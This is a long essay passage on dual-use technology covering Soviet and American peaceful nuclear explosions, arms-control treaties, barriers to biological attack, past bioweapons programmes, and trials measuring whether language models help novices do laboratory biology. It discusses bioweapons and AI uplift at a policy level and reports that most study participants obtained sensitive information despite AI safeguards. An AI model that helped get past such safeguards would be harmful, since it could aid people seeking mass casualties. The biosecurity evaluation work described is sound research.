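The first Soviet peaceful nuclear explosion, in January 1965, had a yield of 140 kilotons and left a crater 408 metres wide in a dry riverbed in Kazakhstan. The crater filled with water, which farmers were still giving to their cattle in the 1990s. About a fifth of the radioactivity escaped into the air, and the United States and Japan detected some of it over Japan, which appeared to breach the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. Soviet planners also wanted to use several hundred nuclear explosives to dig part of a canal that would carry northern river water towards the Caspian Sea. They gave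 up after a trial crater slumped and the government withdrew its support because of environmental objections.

The gas wells are probably the best evidence that a nuclear explosion can do useful work. Nuclear explosions sealed four of them after every other technique available in the Soviet Union had failed. But Nordyke thinks conventional American methods might have worked.

The Soviet programme of peaceful nuclear explosions stopped when President Gorbachev suspended nuclear testing in 1989, but it already had two serious problems. James Schlesinger pointed out the economic one soon after joining the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1971. The explosions could matter to the economy only if people used them widely, which would create many radioactive sites near many communities. Russia now has to restrict and monitor activity at more than 100 sites forever.

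The other problem was that anyone who learns to design a better explosive for a gas field also learns something about designing a better bomb. Plowshare ran 16 tests just to develop its devices, more than its number of field experiments. Negotiators who wanted to ban weapons tests but keep peaceful explosions spent decades trying to get around this. They considered keeping a stockpile of old devices under international guard, and letting the other side inspect the blueprints. In 1977 Soviet negotiators suggested that each country use the other's devices, or that the two develop them together. The Americans showed little interest, and within two weeks the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed to suspend peaceful explosions for as long as a test ban lasted.

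Outsiders also had trouble telling whether an explosion was peaceful. In 1969 and 1970 the Soviet Union set off three large explosions on a plateau east of the Caspian, officially to study craters for water storage, but nobody ever stored water in them. According to unconfirmed newspaper reports in the 1990s, the real aim was to find a site for testing very large weapons. Nordyke considers this explanation consistent with the history of Soviet testing.

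### India's test and the asteroid problem

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. In Article V, the nuclear powers promised to make the potential benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions available to other members without discrimination. The United States proposed the article partly to win over reluctant countries such as India, Argentina and Brazil. It later studied several projects using such explosions with other governments, but none went ahead.

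India stayed out of the treaty, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert. It called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion experiment", meant partly to study how rock fractures. It had earlier told international meetings that it was interested in mining copper with explosions. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, according to Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion*. Canada soon withdrew its support for the Indian nuclear programme. Raja Ramanna, who led the team that developed the device, said in 1997 that the test "was a bomb". He also said that "an explosion is an explosion, a gun is a gun", according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

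Ramanna's remark doesn't settle what the Indian government wanted in 1974. The Wilson Center's *The Imagined Arsenal* describes a long debate about this. Some scholars think India was following a strategic plan for an arsenal, while others think the test had more to do with domestic politics and foreign policy. The device could have been the same in either case.

Deflecting asteroids is one peaceful use of nuclear explosives that still attracts serious research. If astronomers found a dangerous asteroid with little time to spare, ramming it with a spacecraft, as NASA did in its DART experiment, would not be enough, according to Gough (2026), in *Asteroids' Oddball Shapes Make Deflecting Them Challenging*. A nuclear device detonated nearby could do more. Space has no air to carry a shock wave, but X-rays from the explosion would vaporize part of the surface, and the escaping material would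 push the asteroid the other way. Chinese rocket researchers recently examined two scenarios for using nuclear devices this way, which Tomaswick (2026), in *Nuking An Asteroid on Short Notice Could Save Us*, describes as a last line of defence. New simulations from Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, suggest that where the X-rays land on a lumpy asteroid could matter enormously, according to Rummler (2026), in *Asteroid defense hits a lump in the road*. The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in space, so its members would have to amend it or set it aside.

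Other proposals are much more speculative. *Nuclear Explosions for Large Scale Carbon Sequestration* (2025) suggests a gigantic explosion deep under the ocean to lock away 30 years of carbon dioxide emissions. It assumes that the blast would not cause a global catastrophe. It also assumes a nuclear explosive too large for any military to deploy, which would hardly be a weapon.

Nuclear explosives are not purely destructive. They have sealed burning gas wells and helped geologists study the Earth's mantle, and one might someday save a city, or all of civilization, from an asteroid. But after three decades of well-funded effort, neither superpower found an everyday use that justified the contamination and the help it gave to weapons designers. A warhead already mounted on a missile is almost purely destructive.

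### Two ladders

Much of the disagreement about whether nuclear technology is dual-use comes from people describing it at different levels, which range from general knowledge to a weapon ready for use. Biology has a similar range.

| Level | Fission | Peaceful uses | Biology | Peaceful uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Nuclear physics | Very many | Genetics | Very many |
| Tools | Reactors and enrichment plants | Many | Gene editing and DNA synthesis | Very many |
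| Material | Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium | Few | A dangerous pathogen | Many |
| Weapon | A warhead | Almost none | A pathogen prepared for release | Almost none |
| Force | Missiles with crews and targets | None | A biological arsenal | None |

Nuclear physics is useful far beyond power stations. The philosopher Nicholas Evans, in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), lists cancer treatment, medical scans, hardier crops and the inspection of metal and concrete under load. The study of the atom also contributed to modern electronics. Reactors and enrichment plants are dual-use in a more worrying way, because the same equipment can serve civilian and military purposes. India made the plutonium for its bomb in a research reactor. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most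 power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, but the plants can continue to the roughly 90 per cent typical of weapons.

There are fewer peaceful uses at the next step. Some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, some producers of medical isotopes have used it, and a few countries recycle plutonium as reactor fuel, but most countries with nuclear power don't need either material in a form suitable for a bomb. The only peaceful uses for warheads are those that Plowshare and its Soviet counterpart explored, and a missile force on alert has no peaceful use.

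Peaceful uses remain common further along the path to a biological weapon than to a nuclear one. Researchers need dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines, tests and drugs, and hospitals culture them from sick patients. Botulinum toxin, which Evans calls the most potent poison in the world, is also a common medicine for muscle spasms. The peaceful uses disappear when someone grows a pathogen in bulk and prepares it for release. An inspector has much less reason for alarm on finding a vial of anthrax bacteria in a veterinary laboratory than on finding weapons-grade uranium in a country with no declared use for it.

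The usual contrast between nuclear weapons and genetic engineering compares a specific weapon with a general set of methods, so the methods naturally look more benign. The difference between the two fields nearly disappears when we compare basic science with basic science, or weapons with weapons. The two premises about value therefore mostly reflect this mismatch in level, and are little evidence that fission and biology are different kinds of technology.

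### Where the fields really differ

Some people have argued that nuclear technology and biology are too different to compare. A 2004 report by the US National Academy of Sciences contrasted fissile materials with pathogens. Bomb materials are hard and expensive to make, come in only two main kinds, can be counted, and give off radiation that detectors can pick up from a distance. Pathogens are mostly found in nature and are cheap to grow. More than 20 are suitable for warfare, many ordinary laboratories hold them, and no available technology detects them from afar. Because they reproduce, an inventory of them is unreliable, and a thief who takes a few bacteria may soon have billions.

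Evans objects that this compares a narrow class with a broad one. Fissile materials are the most dangerous and closely guarded radioactive substances, whereas "pathogens" covers everything from smallpox to the *Salmonella* that a cult in Oregon put in salad bars, making hundreds of people ill but killing nobody. It would be fairer to compare pathogens with radioactive materials in general, many of which are easy to find. In 1987 two men in Goiânia, Brazil, took a capsule of caesium-137 from an abandoned hospital site. An American teenager, David Hahn, tried to build a reactor in his mother's potting shed with material from smoke detectors, old clocks and camping lanterns. He failed, but the federal government had to clean up the shed. Terrorists could use such materials in a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter them.

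This shows that nuclear materials are not all locked away, and that biology is not the only field in which dangerous material turns up in everyday places. But a dirty bomb can't set off a nuclear explosion or spread from person to person, so it could not plausibly kill millions. For harm on that scale, the relevant comparison is still between fissile material and the worst pathogens.

A biological attack is much less predictable than a nuclear one. Evans cites a model of an anthrax attack in which 660,000 people die if doctors give antibiotics only to those who already have symptoms, but perhaps 10,000 die under a much better response. The weather also matters, and sunlight can kill some agents. Public health measures and weather have little effect on a nuclear explosion. But only states have so far built nuclear technology from scratch, while Evans thinks individuals may eventually be able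 to make their own biological equipment. If they can, that would matter more than any difference in how useful the two fields are.

### Drawing the line by purpose

Governments banned biological and chemical weapons using a rule called the general purpose criterion, which defines a weapon by what people intend to do with a substance. Banning everything that might go into such a weapon would have shut down hospitals and factories.

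Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has two parts. According to *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety*, the first bars members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping microbes, other biological agents or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as making vaccines or testing protective equipment, justifies both the type and the amount. The second part covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Article I doesn't list any organisms, so it also applies to microbes that nobody has made yet.

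The Chemical Weapons Convention has a longer definition, which OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* sets out in three parts. (The OPCW is the international body that carries out the convention.)

- Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them are chemical weapons, unless someone intends them for a permitted purpose and holds them in types and quantities that fit that purpose.
- Munitions and devices are chemical weapons if their makers specifically designed them to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals.
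- Other equipment is a chemical weapon if its makers specifically designed it for direct use with those munitions.

Waterworks use chlorine to kill germs in drinking water, and armies used it in the First World War to choke soldiers, whose lungs filled with fluid. A tank of chlorine at a waterworks is lawful, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if a government decides to release it over a village.

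The rule about quantity gives outsiders something to measure, since they can't inspect intentions directly. If a government says its chlorine is for one small town's water supply but has stored enough for a hundred cities, the amount doesn't fit the stated purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), calls the quantity rule an objective element added to the test of intent. The permitted amount is tiny for a nerve agent such as sarin, which has almost no civilian use. Researchers may use only as much as they need to test protective equipment and antidotes, according to *Review of Current Achievements in Dendrimers and Nanomaterials*.

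The convention classifies hardware by its design, so an artillery shell designed to spread chlorine is a chemical weapon even if it is empty and stored miles from any chlorine. This fits the ladder quite well, because such a shell has no peaceful use. The convention classifies things with many peaceful uses by their purpose instead.

Purpose is an imperfect test because purposes can change quickly and governments can lie about them. Protective research is especially hard to classify, because a laboratory testing a mask or a vaccine may need the agent it is defending against. Inspections and export controls can help, but they can't remove the ambiguity.

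Governments eventually stopped judging nuclear explosions by their purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its non-nuclear members to acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", so they could receive the benefits of peaceful explosions under Article V only if a nuclear power kept control of the device. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 goes further and bans weapons tests and "any other nuclear explosion" (quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). China held out for an exception for peaceful explosions until June 1996, then settled for a proposal to reconsider the question at a later conference. The test-ban treaty had still not entered into force by April 2026, according to *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026).

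Governments could accept a rule that made no exception for peaceful nuclear explosions because they had found little use for such explosions and no reliable way to stop them from helping a weapons programme. A chlorine ban with no exception for peaceful uses would leave many towns without safe drinking water.

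## What stands between genetic engineering and a biological catastrophe?

People with diabetes once injected insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, and manufacturers needed about two tons of pig parts to get eight ounces of it. In 1978 scientists in California put the gene for human insulin into bacteria, which then made the hormone. American regulators approved the product in 1982. It was the first medicine made with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. About nine million people have type 1 diabetes and would die without insulin, and engineered microbes now make most of the world's supply.

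Gene editing has helped far fewer people so far. Regulators in Britain and the United States approved the first CRISPR medicine, Casgevy, for sickle cell disease in late 2023. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. Casgevy has a US list price of $2.2 million and requires chemotherapy, so most of the millions of people with the disease can't get it yet.

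A genetic engineering laboratory has many of the skills and machines that a weapons programme would use, but it is still a long way from being able to kill large numbers of people.

### The barriers

Policy analysts usually divide the path to a biological attack into stages, any of which can stop an attacker.

| Barrier | What an attacker would need | Choice or competence? |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | A wish to cause mass harm, and the will to persist | Choice |
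| Knowledge | An understanding of dangerous agents and how they behave | Competence |
| Hands-on skill | Technique and judgement that written instructions convey badly | Competence |
| Materials | The organism, equipment and supplies | Competence, but suppliers can choose to refuse |
| Production | Enough of the agent, in a state that can still cause disease | Competence |
| Delivery | A way to expose many people | Competence, and a final decision to go ahead |

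Motive is the only barrier that depends entirely on what the attacker wants. Students and drug companies acquire most of the competence on this list for good reasons, and they acquire more as equipment gets cheaper and methods improve. Competence can therefore become less of a barrier without anyone intending harm, and as it does, safety depends more on motive.

The harm also depends on the disease. Anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another, so the number of victims depends on how much an attacker makes and how well it disperses. A contagious disease requires a smaller quantity and less effective dispersal, which is why people concerned about millions of deaths worry mainly about pandemics. But nobody could confine a pandemic to an enemy, which should deter most people with a particular enemy in mind.

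Suppose a determined attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting past each of the five barriers of competence, and that success at one doesn't affect the others. The chance of getting past all five is about 3 per cent. Help that raises the chance at one barrier to 90 per cent raises the overall chance to only about 6 per cent, but the same help at all five raises it to about 59 per cent. These percentages are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful, because a group that is good at one stage will probably be good at the next. A capable group would therefore have a much better chance than this calculation suggests, and an incompetent group a much worse one.

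### Three programmes that lacked different things

The Soviet biological weapons programme had skill, money and state backing. The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it broke the treaty on an enormous scale. From the early 1970s, Biopreparat hid much of the military programme inside a civilian drug industry. By some estimates, the programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. It prepared smallpox, plague and anthrax for use in war, and its geneticists worked on strains that would resist antibiotics. Western governments learned much of this from two senior scientists who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

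Even with these resources, the work was difficult. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argues that secrecy and bad management held the Soviet programme back. People learn practical know-how by working together, she says, and the programme kept its scientists apart. It still produced tested weapons and factories that could make agents by the ton. There is no good evidence that Soviet leaders ordered an attack with these weapons during the Cold War. The programme's best-known victims were Soviet citizens, at least 66 of whom died in 1979 after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk.

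By that stage, the Soviet biological arsenal was more like a missile force than a gene-editing laboratory. A lack of technical skill no longer prevented its use, and a few leaders could have ordered it.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader preached that the world was about to end, had a motive to cause a biological catastrophe, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars by most estimates, and several trained scientists. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died from these attempts. In 1993 members sprayed a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of one of their buildings, and neighbours complained about the smell. Scientists later analysed a sample and found a strain used to vaccinate animals.

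Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum for a 2011 Center for a New American Security study and concluded that the group had found chemical weapons easier to develop than biological ones. Its chemists made the sarin that the group released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Aum is the best evidence that motive and money are not enough. But it is a single case from thirty years ago, and some of its failure was due to bad luck or poor judgement that another group might avoid.

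In the third case, the attacker apparently already had the necessary expertise. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges. In 2011 a panel of the US National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not show where the spores had come from, so the FBI's conclusion also rests on circumstantial evidence that no court has tested.

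If the FBI was right, Ivins got the knowledge, skill and material for the attack from a programme to protect people from anthrax. The sender may not have intended to kill many people, since the first letters included advice to take penicillin. The attack therefore doesn't show how many people an insider could kill.

The Soviet Union never decided to attack, Aum lacked competence in biology, and the letter writer seems to have lacked either the wish or the means to kill on a large scale. Someone with an army microbiologist's training and Aum's intentions would be far more dangerous than any of them. Such people appear to be very rare, perhaps partly because expertise takes years of patient work among colleagues, which few people bent on mass murder would complete. If that is what has prevented a catastrophe, anything that quickly gave expertise to people who already had the motive would make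 one more likely.

### Research that gave away more than its authors wanted

Scientists can lower the knowledge barrier while trying to do something useful. In the late 1990s a team in Canberra was trying to control the mice that periodically overrun Australian farms. It hoped to turn mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice but not people, into a vaccine that would make mice infertile. The team added a mouse gene for a protein that helps regulate the immune system. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and about half of a group of vaccinated mice.

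The team published the result in the *Journal of Virology* in 2001. Readers immediately asked whether a similar change could make smallpox deadlier or defeat the vaccine against it. Nobody knows whether the result would carry over from mice to people. Defenders of publication said that earlier papers had pointed in this direction and that governments needed to know about the problem to prepare for it. Critics replied that a published demonstration saves the next person from guessing whether the idea works.

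The dispute over H5N1 bird flu was larger because the danger was easier to picture. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but did not pass easily between people. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. Both teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve to cause a pandemic, so that health agencies could watch for the warning signs in birds.

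In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish two papers on altered flu viruses without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. This was an extraordinary request for publicly funded research on a public health problem. The next month, flu researchers announced a voluntary pause, which lasted about a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared in full that year. The revised papers made the results look somewhat less alarming. In Fouchier's experiments, for example, none of the ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air died of it.

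How much these papers would help an attacker depends on which barrier is hardest to pass. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that practical know-how is the real obstacle, a paper mostly helps people who are already experts. But publication is permanent, and more people can use a paper as the other barriers fall. The benefits are also uncertain. Critics doubted that health agencies could act on a list of worrying mutations, because the agencies sampled few viruses and many other mutations might have the same effect.

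None of these researchers misused anything. Someone would still have to choose to turn their results into a weapon, but their work may have increased the number of people who could do so.

### Why biological weapons make poor deterrents

Nuclear weapons can be useful without being detonated because an opponent can be fairly sure of what they would do. Biological weapons lack this advantage. When President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, he described their consequences as "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable". Symptoms also take days to appear, so a biological reprisal might do little to stop an advancing army.

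When a weapon's effects are unpredictable, deterrence requires a higher chance of retaliation. In the earlier example, a potential attacker had 10 to gain and 990 to lose, and a 1 per cent chance of retaliation was enough to deter. If the attacker thinks a biological reprisal has a one in ten chance of causing the full loss and would otherwise have no effect, the chance of retaliation would have to exceed 10 per cent.

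A contagious weapon also threatens its owner. The disease could spread back across the border or reach an ally, and a government would struggle to hide a campaign to vaccinate its own population first. An opponent might therefore doubt that any sane government would carry out the threat. Nuclear threats can be hard to believe for similar reasons, but governments have spent decades making them credible with visible forces and exercises.

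The need for secrecy does the most to weaken biological weapons as a deterrent. A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, but a government that announced a biological arsenal would be admitting that it had breached the Biological Weapons Convention and telling its enemies which vaccines and drugs to stockpile. Gregory Koblentz argues in *Pathogens as Weapons* (2003) that this is one of the main reasons biological weapons make poor strategic deterrents. Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents by the time of the 1991 Gulf War, but admitted it only in 1995. The United States suspected this before the war and vaccinated about 150,000 of its troops against anthrax, but the suspicion did not stop it from attacking Iraqi forces.

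A government can get much of what it wants from nuclear warheads without launching them, while biological weapons offer far less unless someone uses them. This probably helps explain why most governments gave up biological weapons with little resistance. It also means a group that still wants them is more likely to want them for an attack.

Deterring a biological attack is a separate problem, since the threatened punishment need not be biological. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that distinguishes states from individuals. Denying information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state can usually obtain both, so other governments mostly have to deter it. Preventing an attack by an individual therefore depends heavily on how hard the necessary skills are to acquire.

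### Does AI lower the barriers?

By early 2025, large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, were outscoring specialists on written biology tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to carry out experiments successfully.

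*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether LLMs help novices do laboratory biology. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without LLMs and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out which materials they needed. Their five tasks modelled the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus used in gene therapy.

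In the main test, four people in the LLM group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks. More of the LLM group succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The LLM group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

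This does not prove that LLMs made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without LLMs and 40 per cent with them, but there were so few successes in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with no effect or with a doubling, but not with the dramatic effects that some people feared. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

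Part of the failure came from bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the LLM group's transcripts and notebooks. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection, which could be done on a computer and needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, 12 of whom finished the task, a success rate of 21 per cent for the hands-on part. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could work, which raises that success rate to 41 per cent.

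The higher figure could partly reflect ability, since people who chose well may also have had more practical skill. But it suggests that lack of practical skill was a smaller obstacle than the headline result implied, and that poor advice from the models was a larger one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. They expect a new trial could find a larger effect.

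Researchers disagree about how much protection the need for practical skill provides. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object to treating all such skill alike. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, while diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years of experience. They argue that some routes to harm need only the basic skills. The Active Site trial supports both sides to some extent. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, but about 19 in 20 participants did not finish the central sequence in eight weeks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and no need for secrecy.

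AI makes a much bigger difference to biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than novices using them. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the companies' safeguards. The study involved no laboratory work, and participants knew whether they had been assigned an LLM, so their expectations may have affected how hard they tried.

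Most other trials have been too small to settle much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists two laboratory studies from 2025. One had eight participants and found no sign that AI helped, while the other had ten and found a trend towards AI helping. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial that compared how well two models helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial had few participants and no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant.

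Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training could gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Experts would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, can now run some specialised biological design software by themselves. More people can therefore use the software, and experts can test far more designs.

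Automation could eventually reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, reports that leading models match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology and programming. In one demonstration, a model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA. This procedure is routine and far from making a weapon, but many of Active Site's novices failed at this kind of step.

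Experts and experienced forecasters overestimated both the novices and the models in the Active Site trial. Before they knew the results, they expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the LLM group to complete the central tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. It makes sense that the risk would rise less than fivefold if laboratory skill is only one of several barriers.

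### What the developers conclude

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat their newest models as a serious biological risk, though not the most serious kind they define. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

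Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Expert teams had 16 hours to work on demanding biological problems with the model's help. Most participants said the task would have been impossible in that time without it, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at searching the literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that the company has not made clear what result would have changed it.

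Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, and doubts, without being certain, that it deserves the higher "Critical" rating. SecureBio, an outside assessor, found in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the model scored about 61 per cent on a difficult virology test on which human experts score about 22 per cent. The model's results on other tests were mixed compared with earlier models, and SecureBio saw no sudden jump in biological capability.

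These judgements rest largely on written tests and planning exercises, where AI looks strongest. The best laboratory evidence comes from models that were more than a year old by the end of 2026, and nobody has published a trial of comparable size with 2026 models. This evidence suggests that AI has greatly lowered the knowledge barrier but, as of mid-2025, had lowered the skill barrier only a little for beginners.

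Some of the people whose work comes closest to weapons development already have the skills for it. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. These cases don't prove that anyone intended to build a weapon, since much legitimate research on dangerous diseases could also support weapons development. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a month earlier Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests its public model blocked by about 85 per cent, because the filters were stopping harmless work. Anthropic kept the blocks on virology and toxicology, where a vaccine researcher and an attacker may well ask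 the same question.

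## Does the user's choice clear the tool and its makers?

The scientists who made mousepox deadlier were trying to control mice. If someone used their paper to build a weapon, most people would blame that person first, and many would add that knowledge, like any tool, is neither good nor bad in itself. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who takes this view of objects and algorithms. She writes that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps people deliver pizzas. Philosophers call this view the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that artifacts carry no moral values and that only their uses can be good or bad.

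The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the fullest defence of the thesis in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If an artifact contained moral values, people could identify them by examining it.
2. Nobody can identify moral values that way.
3. So artifacts contain no moral values.

Pitt thinks of a value as a person's endorsement of a state of affairs, which moves that person to act, and a bridge can't endorse anything. He discusses the low overpasses on Long Island, which the city planner Robert Moses is said to have ordered to stop buses from bringing Black New Yorkers to the beaches, though historians dispute the story. A blueprint gives the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing on it marks either number as racist. The finished bridge is only stone and pavement, so Pitt asks of the values in it, "How much do they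 weigh?" He adds that people see different things in the same object. A university president may see a football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players see it as a route to a professional career.

Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, disputes both premises. One is that values in artifacts would have to be identifiable, and Miller replies that they often work best when nobody notices them. For example, few people realise that the bars dividing a city bench into seats are there to keep homeless people from lying down. Heyndels agrees about the bench but thinks Pitt can accept it, because someone with the right knowledge can still identify a value that is hard to spot. A programmer could tell from Twitter's code whether it favours the owner's posts, even though most people couldn't.

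Miller disputes the claim that nobody can identify values in artifacts, saying that people can read some values directly, as when a road sign warns of danger and its surface reflects the headlights of passing cars. Heyndels thinks this argument also fails, because Pitt can reply that the sign's message gets its meaning only from human readers, not from the metal and paint.

More usefully, Miller also proposes a test. An object embodies the value of a task if the task is itself good or bad, the object needs certain physical features to do it well, and nothing else reasonably explains those features. The furnaces in the Nazi death camps, which Miller discusses, seem to meet these conditions. They had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did not keep different people's ashes apart, which a crematorium for grieving families would have to do.

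### From matter to function

Heyndels thinks Pitt is wrong to treat artifacts as only physical objects. A complete physical description of a hammer would include its mass and shape, but not whether it was a good hammer or a defective one, because that depends on what hammers are for. A proper description of an artifact therefore has to include its function, and researchers routinely discover functions. Biologists work out what an organ does for an animal, and historians search the records for a designer's intentions, as they have with Moses. If an intended function can be good or bad, and people can find out what it is, then they can find values in artifacts.

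A defender of Pitt could answer that the historian has learned only about Moses, not about the bridge. That is fair if a bridge is only its stone and pavement, but we describe many objects by facts that no physical examination would reveal. Miller's example is a five-dollar bill, which really is money, but only because people share the belief that it is. The dispute is partly about what we count as belonging to an object, and I doubt that evidence alone could settle it. Heyndels still has an easier task than Pitt. Pitt says that artifacts *cannot* carry values, so his critics can accept that many tools are neutral and still refute him with one convincing exception.

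Functions can come from designers, from users or from nobody's intention at all. Alfred Nobel apparently did not mean dynamite for killing people, but others have used it that way so often that killing helps explain why people still make it. Heyndels therefore counts killing among its functions, and thinks the values an artifact carries can change as its uses do. A 2009 HP camera followed a white woman's face but not a black man's, a harm that apparently nobody intended. Heyndels says such products go against fairness even if their designers meant well, and that designers can be at fault for not checking.

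Neither author discusses nuclear warheads or gene editing, but Heyndels's categories apply to them fairly easily.

| | Warhead on a missile | Gene-editing kit | General AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its makers intend | To destroy, or to threaten destruction | To change DNA | To help with a very wide range of tasks |
| What most users do with it | Keep it ready, to deter attack | Research and treatment | Ordinary work and questions |
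| A harm it might do that nobody intends | Push a rival into building more warheads | Lead to cures that only rich patients can get | Serve some groups of people worse than others |

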